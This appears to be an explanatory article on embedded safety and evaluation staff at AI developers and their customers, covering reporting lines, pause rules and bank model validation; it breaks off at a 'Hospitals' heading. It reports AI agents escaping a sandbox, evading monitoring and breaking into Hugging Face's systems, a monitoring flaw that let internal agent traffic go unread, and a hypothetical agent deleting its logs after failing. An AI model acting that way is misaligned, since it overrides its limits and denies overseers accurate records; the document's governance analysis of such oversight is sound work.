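# Embedded safety and evaluation staff at organisations that deploy frontier AI models

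## What embedded safety staff are and where they work

Embedded safety staff work inside an organisation that uses a highly capable AI model. They test the model, assess the risks of using it and explain the results to decision-makers. Some are employees of the organisation, while others come from the company that sells the model or from an independent body that has negotiated desk space and system access. They work at companies that train the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and at those companies' customers, including banks, hospitals, government agencies and defence departments. AI companies have employed their own safety staff for years, but embedding outsiders is much newer. The first known case at an AI developer dates from March 2026, and the public record still consists of a handful of engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

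### Models, agents, evaluations and monitors

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The set of models that qualify changes quickly. In *AI #197*, an early December 2026 issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest. A developer is a company that trains frontier models.

An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. It receives a goal, issues a command or opens a file, reads the result and picks the next step, sometimes repeating this for hours with no person involved. An agent with permission to change a database can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it.

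An evaluation is a structured test in which the tester sets a model tasks, scores the results and infers what the model can do or tends to do. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them the way a user asks a question. To test an agent, the tester also has to supply tools, files and some imitation of a working computer system. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that checks what agents do once they are in use and flags suspect behaviour for a person to look at.

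In most outside testing, the tester has examined little beyond the model itself, working remotely through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program sends requests to another). The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without its usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide and written answers to a questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. External review of this kind can support a fair judgement of what a model can do. But it is a weak way to find out which company systems an agent may write to, or whether anyone reads the monitor's flags at the weekend, because on those points an outside tester has at best the company's own answers.

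Those surroundings can greatly affect how a model behaves. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, the company's agents got out of their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), evaded its monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran in the set-up behind the public ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The figure is OpenAI's own and makes its product look good, but even a much smaller gap would make results from one set-up a poor guide to the risk in another. In August, OpenAI (2026) gave a similar account of incidents at two outside testing partners, where the test configurations and controls, combined with more capable models, had let activity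 go beyond its intended boundaries.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the research institute GovAI, describes a small flaw that METR found while working inside Anthropic. Anthropic's software sorted agent traffic by source, partly so that monitors would read the right traffic. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program takes from the machine it runs on, caused the software to misclassify the traffic of internal agents, and the monitors then became much less likely to read it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Querying the model through an API would not have revealed the flaw, because it lay outside the model.

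Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could in principle build a copy of its internal environment for remote testers, but they doubt that it would be adequate. Developers keep retraining their models and giving them new tools and permissions, so the copy would need constant updating, and testers would have trouble verifying that it matched the live system. This objection seems right for monitoring and permissions. It is weaker for questions about raw capability, such as whether a model can write a working exploit, because testers can often answer these well from outside.

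### Developers as users of their own models

Developers sell their models and also use them internally for research, coding and operations. This internal use includes models they have not released. Staff have models write code, run experiments, and train, test or monitor other models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from agents that developers use internally.

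Internal use often begins before release, so a check just before a model goes on sale comes too late to cover it. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, though the argument was then largely about what might happen. By the end of summer 2026, there were actual cases. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Charnock and colleagues list three incidents in which Anthropic's internal models reached the internet from misconfigured cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' production systems, and a similar incident involving a Meta model.

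A customer organisation is one that uses a frontier model made by someone else. Its safety staff ask much the same questions as a developer's, such as what the agent can access, who is monitoring it, and what people do with its output when they are busy. But the two groups can see different things. An assessor at a hospital can find out which patient records an assistant opens and whether doctors check its summaries, but can use the model only through the vendor's interface and knows little about how the vendor trained it. An assessor at the developer can examine training data and unfinished versions of the model, and knows very little about the hospital's wards.

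Nearly all the detailed published accounts of embedded work concern developers. The argument that risk depends on permissions, monitoring and working habits extends fairly easily to a bank or a ministry, but there it rests more on analogy than on reported findings.

### Four arrangements

People do this job under four arrangements, which differ most in who pays the salary and who gets the results.

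| Arrangement | Example | Employer | Who receives the findings | What the person can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety staff | Anthropic's risk assessment teams | The organisation that uses the model | Its own managers; outsiders get what it chooses or has to publish | Internal systems, records and colleagues, as the post requires |
| Vendor-placed staff | A developer's engineer stationed at a bank | The developer | The customer's project managers, and the developer | The customer's systems as far as the contract allows, plus the developer's knowledge of the model |
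| Embedded evaluators | METR's team at Anthropic | An independent body | The developer and, through published reports, the public | Roughly what the developer's own risk assessors see, with agreed exceptions |
| Resident state inspectors | Examiners stationed in large banks | The state | The regulator | What the law entitles the regulator to inspect |

Developers and evaluators describe outsiders' access by comparing it with that of in-house staff. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (15 October 2026). They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*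 reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risks that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Such sharing may help the team as much as the hardware does, because much of what an assessor needs to know is undocumented.

Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which evaluators have access to systems, staff and unpublished information comparable to that of employees who do similar work. They accept that evaluators could have this access remotely, but prefer on-site work because it gives richer context and quicker conversations, and because a developer can protect sensitive systems better in its own building than over the internet.

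Vendor-placed staff usually have another job title, such as "forward-deployed engineer", which the data-analysis company Palantir made familiar. OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired forward-deployed engineers, who are on the developer's payroll but work with a customer's teams to fit the model to the customer's systems. Their first task is to get the product working. They do embedded safety work only if they also test how the model behaves in that setting and report the risks, and they do it for an employer that wants the contract to go well.

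The practice of using resident inspectors comes from older industries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that during the European Central Bank's temporary on-site inspections, the inspected bank must provide secured offices and workstations in a lockable room, along with read-only access to the relevant systems. Evaluators at an AI developer work under similar day-to-day rules. However, a bank is legally required to admit its examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Every embedded evaluator that Anthropic or OpenAI has named so far is a private body.

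Some engagements don't fit neatly into the table. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is placing researchers at OpenAI, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the results. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. That is a fair comparison judging by who receives the findings, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report (a developer's written case that the risks from its models are at a stated level) and needs approval to publish, so its role is closer to external review.

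Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business is Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Faculty would not meet. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though developers have given it access and tokens, the units they use to meter model use.

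### From the first pilot to the agreements of autumn 2026

Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, looking for weaknesses before they caused trouble. METR published the results on 26 March. Before that, METR's work on Anthropic's safety case had consisted of reviewing the company's reports from outside. The next engagement, also small and short, followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done and why.

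AI companies made larger commitments in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. The AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions on 18 September. At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for independent assessment of their safety controls.

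Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, was the first to place a team on terms close to the September pledge. A week later, METR published the results of another exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks stress-testing the company's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. External review also continued, with METR publishing reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

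On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the division of labour:

- Apollo Research, which specialises in models that deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look at alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
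- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. Apollo is following a method it proposed in September. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The OpenAI engagement covers four such claims, including the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

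People disagree about whether these agreements honour Altman's promise. Zvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners, but pointed out that they are short pilots that give partners much less access than employees have, and that none involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge, which Zvi read as a possible retreat to a weaker commitment.

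The latest development is a proposal to require embedded evaluators by law. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) listed them among five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that Anthropic had begun working with them. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) objected that his proposals as a whole would not stop the most dangerous advances, which is an objection to the package more than to embedded evaluators. Illinois already requires large developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with its AI safety law, but an annual audit is a much smaller demand than a permanent team with employee-level access.

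## Choosing the employer and the reporting line

An organisation that creates an embedded safety post has to decide whom the holder will report to. A reporting line is the chain of people who direct, appraise and can dismiss a member of staff, and who receive their findings. Different people can fill these roles. For example, a tester can work with a product team every day while someone outside the team sets her pay and reads her results. The organisation must also decide how far to separate the people she works with from the people she reports to, and how much power to give whoever reads her results.

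### The three lines model

Banks, insurers and many other large companies organise risk work on the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run an activity and own its risks, such as a bank's traders. The second line is risk managers and compliance officers, who set limits, question what the traders do and report to senior management. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. They report to the board of directors so that the chief executive can't quietly drop an unwelcome finding.

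At an AI developer, the people who train a model and give its agents permissions are in the first line. Many safety engineers are too, though less obviously, because someone who builds a monitor has a stake in it working. Staff who test the model and its safeguards, and who can object to a release, do second-line work. An internal auditor would examine the process around that work, checking whether testing happened when company policy required it, whether the results reached the chief executive unaltered, and whether anyone fixed the problem afterwards. This takes some machine-learning skill, but less than the testing does.

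The governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued for this in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, which he first circulated in 2023. He wrote that internal audit could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer whistleblowers a point of contact. He also conceded that audit slows work down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. His case rests mainly on experience in other industries, which doesn't show that internal audit would work at a company whose methods change every few months.

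### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. It puts one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), in charge of carrying out the policy. The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees resources for the policy, receives reports of breaches and makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

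Every three to six months, Anthropic's internal experts draft a risk report. They collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from some trusted outsiders, and send it with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead. They share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

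So the board and the Trust normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. However, both must explicitly approve the risk report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in justifying a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February version, describes the trigger more broadly, as any decision partly based on such an argument. This difference in wording could matter a good deal in a close case. The RSO makes the judgement calls on interpretation, so an executive who wants to proceed may also help decide whether the board's approval is necessary.

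The Trust has gained some power this year. Since the April update to the policy, it can request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy changes). It also receives regular briefings, and the board consults it before changing the policy. But the policy gives it no veto over an ordinary release.

Under Anthropic's policy, the RSO appears able to block a release by withholding approval. The strength of this check is harder to judge in practice, because Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. The RSO also carries out the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and hears complaints that the company has broken it, although the three lines model would separate these tasks.

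Anthropic has partly dealt with the last of these problems. Staff can take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's conduct goes to at least one board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all these complaints, substantiated or not. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted final risk report, which would make it difficult for two executives to hide a finding in it.

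The policy contains something like a limited version of the third line. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a review by an outside firm of whether it followed the main procedures. The outside review explicitly does not assess whether the decisions were good. Procedural checks can still find substantive problems. Looking back in 2024 on its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that one round of evaluations was three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, it admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, which could make a model look less capable than it is.

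### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile a report on what a model can do and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reviews them. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Its recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

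Leadership makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. It can also decide without the SAG taking part. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. Leadership could therefore choose not to reappoint a member who objects too often. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the three lines model is meant to guard against this sort of weakness.

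The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. In its update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The *Preparedness Framework* describes a more passive role, in which the committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, while the full board may reverse a decision. Together, these documents give OpenAI's directors a clearer power to intervene than Anthropic's policy gives the Trust, though they can use it only if a problem reaches them.

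Two documents from 2026 leave the basic arrangement in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet Californian and European legal requirements, refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for deployment decisions. The SAG's recommendations inform the company's written justification for accepting a risk, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, adds that a model needs a safety review to move between stages of development and use. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Staff "may" take a determination to the SAG, so the SAG might not review every decision.

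| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Internal experts, with feedback from colleagues | Staff who compile the reports, then the SAG |
| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive or a designee |
| Who else can delay a release? | The board or the Trust, by refusing approval where marginal risk plays a major role | The Safety and Security Committee |
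| Who can overrule the executives? | No procedure in the policy, though a company's board can normally overrule its chief executive | The board |
| Who audits the process? | Internal reviewers and, about once a year, an outside firm | Legal and compliance staff |

In these texts, neither company provides for an internal audit function that reports to the board on catastrophic risk. Either company may have an audit function for finances or security that also looks at safety, but outsiders can't tell from the published rules.

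OpenAI's rules are also changing. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company expected to update the document before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest capability level. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI had tightened its technical controls in the meantime, but its published rules on who decides were still the ones it had expected to revise by then.

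Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the two accounts. The May framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, but it predates the alleged reorganisation. An organisation that wants credit for a separate risk function could avoid this sort of dispute by publishing the function's size, its head and that person's manager.

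### Stopping work that is already under way

A board committee can meet before a release because the release is scheduled. But a training run can go wrong at any hour, and agents may do damage within minutes, so someone well below board level needs permission to stop a run or an agent.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a rule for when staff should pause an agent's activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Alerts suggesting that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary go to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity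 unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The default is the important part of this rule because it makes doubt enough to stop an expensive job. The people who want to continue have to clear the alert, whereas in most organisations the person who wants to stop has to prove that something is wrong. A junior employee also doesn't have to find a vice-president in the middle of the night. However, up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, even if everyone meets the targets. The research team, whose work would stop, is also one of the teams that judges the alert.

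OpenAI has since built a quicker shutdown system. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November post, a "Control Room" system can halt further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each need to have written their own shutdown procedure. The system makes a stop order effective once someone gives it, but it can't shorten the delay before then, which depends on someone having the authority and nerve to give the order.

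Larger stoppages show that OpenAI will accept substantial delays. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got past network restrictions on 20 September. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, told reporters that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

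These pauses are decent evidence that safety concerns can stop work at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about who can stop it. Press accounts attribute the August decision to the company as a whole, and the break-in had already embarrassed its leaders in public. A better test would be a case in which safety staff stopped a valuable run over a concern that nobody outside the company knew about. Glaese's title also combines responsibility for research and safety. This gives her the authority to act fast, but it also means she must judge conflicts between her own two goals.

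Anthropic's policy has less detail on stopping a run. The company remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, as it made explicit in April. It accepts a duty to delay mainly when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### Safety staff at the Department of War

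Vendor-placed staff report to someone outside the organisation where they work. The best-known case is OpenAI's February 2026 agreement to supply models for classified work at the US Department of War, which followed a dispute between the department and Anthropic. Amodei had rejected the department's "best and final offer" over guardrails on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Smith, 2026, *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW*). President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools.

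OpenAI promised in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) to send forward-deployed engineers with security clearances and to keep "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". It listed these staff among the protections for three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the "social credit" type.

OpenAI doesn't say what it means by "in the loop". In discussions of weapons, the phrase usually means that a machine cannot act until a person approves. Here it might also mean that researchers read logs each week, or that the engineers ring them when something odd happens. The engineers' stated duty is to help the government. The most specific duty OpenAI gives the researchers is to "help improve systems over time", which sounds closer to product development than to inspection.

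OpenAI's announcement leaves out nearly everything one would need to judge the posts:

- how many engineers and researchers there are, and whether the researchers work on site;
- which prompts, outputs and logs they can read, and whether these include live operations;
- who manages them, and who hears an objection;
- whether any of them can suspend a particular use, and who could overrule that decision.

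The company itself has firmer powers. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI controls the safety software around them, including classifiers it can run and update to check for breaches of the red lines. It can also terminate the contract if the department violates the terms. A researcher who saw misuse could presumably ask headquarters to tighten a classifier. Termination is much more drastic, since it would cut off a military customer over a single use, and OpenAI has published nothing about any intermediate steps.

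Secrecy could further weaken the reporting line. A researcher with a clearance can't describe a classified finding to a manager without one. Unless enough people at OpenAI hold the right clearances, including some members of the SAG and of the board committee, a researcher may be able to raise a serious objection only with the customer. This is an inference from how classified work operates, and OpenAI may well have solved the problem, though it has not explained how.

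On 2 March, OpenAI added contract language against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial sources. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. It also planned a working group with AI companies and cloud providers. None of this changed the published role of the embedded staff.

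Arguments for and against the deal have mostly been about other protections. Altman said that the department "agrees with these principles", and OpenAI claimed that its technical controls, contract terms and cleared staff together offered stronger protection than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. Anthropic had doubted that the contract terms it had seen would protect its two red lines. OpenAI answered that the deal now explicitly excluded surveillance and that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on local devices, which the deal does not allow.

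Doubts like Anthropic's matter to the staff because they need grounds on which to object. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A safety researcher may be able to show that a model is unreliable for some task, but under this wording she might also have to argue that the use is unlawful or breaches a testing rule, which is work for a lawyer. OpenAI points out that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so that relaxing them later would not loosen it. That helps if the rules change, but doesn't make them easier for a researcher to apply.

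One clear advantage of staying on the vendor's payroll is that a military commander can't sack an OpenAI employee for raising a concern. The vendor still can, though, and might do so to keep the contract.

### One finding, three routes

Suppose a tester at a developer is examining a coding agent that the company will release to its own staff in three weeks. In four of 200 trial runs (2 per cent), the agent fails its task and then deletes part of its activity log. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. If staff start 10,000 runs a day, roughly 50 to 500 of them would leave monitors with incomplete logs.

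She could take this to the **product manager**. He knows the agent, and by the afternoon he may have an engineer removing its permission to edit logs. If that fix works, this is the fastest route. But he also has a release date. He can say that four cases are too few and ask for another 500 runs, then ask whether the test resembled normal use, and then file the problem as a bug for the next version. Each step is defensible, and the release goes ahead without anyone above him having heard of the tester or decided to overrule her.

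Whistleblowing channels are of limited help here. Anthropic lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general concerns and an anonymous channel for breaches of its scaling policy. A worrying test result is not in itself a breach of policy, and a manager who postpones a repair may not have broken any rule. The tester could post in the forum, but she would be bypassing her manager, and she might reasonably wait until she was surer, by which time the agent would be in use.

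If she reports to a **separate risk function**, the manager can no longer suppress the finding. The risk staff can compare it with problems in other products and put an objection in writing. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The delay now comes from the group, which has other models to review, may ask for a deeper study, and needs the product team's engineers to reproduce the fault. If the group objects, it can only make a recommendation, and the chief executive may accept the risk and release on time, but there is then a record of that decision.

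The **board committee** has the most power but is the worst placed to use it. Directors meet occasionally and depend on a summary, usually prepared by management, in which "four log deletions in 200 runs" can easily become "minor logging issues, under investigation". Even if they see the original figure, they may not know whether 2 per cent is alarming. If they learn of the finding through a periodic risk report like Anthropic's, that might be months after staff began to use the agent. However, only the committee can stop a chief executive who has heard the objection and wants to go ahead anyway.

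No single reporting route looks adequate, so a sensible design uses all of them, with deadlines. The tester tells the product manager and the risk function on the same day. The manager then has, say, five working days to fix the fault or contest it. If the company still wants to release with the problem unresolved, the chief executive signs a short statement accepting the risk, and the committee receives it before the release with the tester's own wording attached. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar process for outside evaluators' findings, in which a named senior safety employee is accountable for the response and serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. This process adds friction, and if a company escalated every odd result, its directors would soon ignore them all. The company therefore needs a severity threshold, which someone outside the product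 team should set.

Product teams can reasonably object that a tester who reports outside the team may stop hearing about design changes, misread a harmless quirk as a danger, or miss a real danger because nobody mentioned the new permission that creates it. Colleagues may also talk less freely to someone who reports on them to another department. A tester without inside knowledge could miss a flaw like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

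But METR's employee was an outsider who picked up that knowledge by working among Anthropic's staff, and answered to METR throughout. Although this is only one case, and the assessor was unusually skilled, it suggests that technical context comes mainly from access and daily contact rather than from reporting to the product manager. It is probably better for most in-house testers to sit with the product team and report to a manager outside it. Colleagues will be somewhat less candid with them, but that is a smaller problem than having a tester's promotion depend on the release date, because she may then know exactly what is wrong and have good reason not to press the point.

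## Setting up the post in a bank, a hospital or a government agency

Customer organisations usually add AI evaluation to an existing post, such as model validator in a bank, clinical safety officer in an English hospital or chief AI officer in a US federal agency, and seldom advertise for an AI evaluator. The people in these posts know their organisation and have some standing in it, which an outsider would need months to acquire. But they did not build the model they are judging, and many work under rules that regulators wrote for statistical tools that turn a borrower's or patient's record into a score.

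### Banks

A bank's model validators check the models that their colleagues use to approve loans, price products and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, which was the main American guidance on this work for 15 years. The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that people who understand a model and have no stake in it criticise it and can get it changed.

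In April 2026 US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the principle of "effective challenge", under which the people who challenge a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence inside the bank to get changes made.

Validators normally assess a model before its first use. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, they examine the design, the assumptions and the builders' choice of data, and compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones. They keep checking after approval, because a model that worked in a boom may fail in a recession. If a bank urgently needs a model before the validators have finished, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

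Each bank decides whom its model validators report to. The agencies warn about conflicting incentives between the groups that build models and those that validate them, but also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. Large banks generally put validators under the chief risk officer, in the second of the three lines. This freedom to choose suits banks of very different sizes, but it gives a validator little to cite when the head of a lending business wants to absorb her team.

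The guidance has a large gap for frontier models because the agencies exclude generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and AI agents in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are left to choose controls for them under their general risk management. Even without the exclusion, the agencies' definition of a model would fit generative AI badly, because it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, and an assistant that drafts a letter to a customer doesn't estimate anything. The guidance is also voluntary, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies planned to ask banks about their use of generative AI and agents "in the near future", according to the OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

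On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. (It calls AI "super intelligence", following an October executive order.) The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with permission to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

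Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how examiners may sort uses into four risk tiers. They consider the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, whether anyone can explain the output, and where the system came from. A new permission can therefore move an agent into a higher tier even when the model hasn't changed, so the validator needs to hear from whoever grants permissions as well as whoever buys models.

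Examiners may also look at the people who supervise an AI system. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and that a high volume of approvals can make the review worthless. For example, a clerk who approves 600 payments in an eight-hour day has an average of 48 seconds for each.

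The framework doesn't bind banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. But Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (October 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer were already asking banks about these matters: how they limit agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether they can audit agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. A bank with nobody able to answer these questions has a good reason to appoint someone.

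British regulators put more weight on named individuals. Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said at the October launch of the regulator's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, that senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports her view that governance should come before deployment. Personal responsibility gives senior managers a strong motive to find someone to test the systems, since they won't do it themselves.

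The Bank of England and the FCA have also measured how much of their AI firms buy from third parties. They surveyed 196 firms for a report published in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI. Third parties supplied 39 per cent of AI systems and 53 per cent of the systems that mattered most to the business. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that third parties supplied a third of AI uses. Legal 500 cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that most of the detailed findings come from only 105 firms. I would trust the 2026 figures more than the apparent rise since the previous survey.

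Most of these figures cover AI of every kind, from fraud scores to chatbots, although generative AI now makes up 56 per cent of the reported systems. Eighty per cent of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2 per cent reported agents with broad autonomy. The evidence on frontier models is narrower. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* covers a September 2026 FCA review of how firms use these models to find weaknesses in their own computer systems. The firms said that the value they got depended less on the model than on the harness, meaning the tools, data, workflows and controls around it. They were describing only their own cyber defence projects, but if they are right, a validator who tests the model alone will miss most of what determines the result.

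*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a position paper that reports no trial, reaches a similar conclusion for lending, compliance and fraud work. It argues that a bank should validate the whole application, including the documents the system retrieves, the tools it can call and the guardrails around it, and should use public benchmark scores only to compare models and screen out weak ones.

### Hospitals

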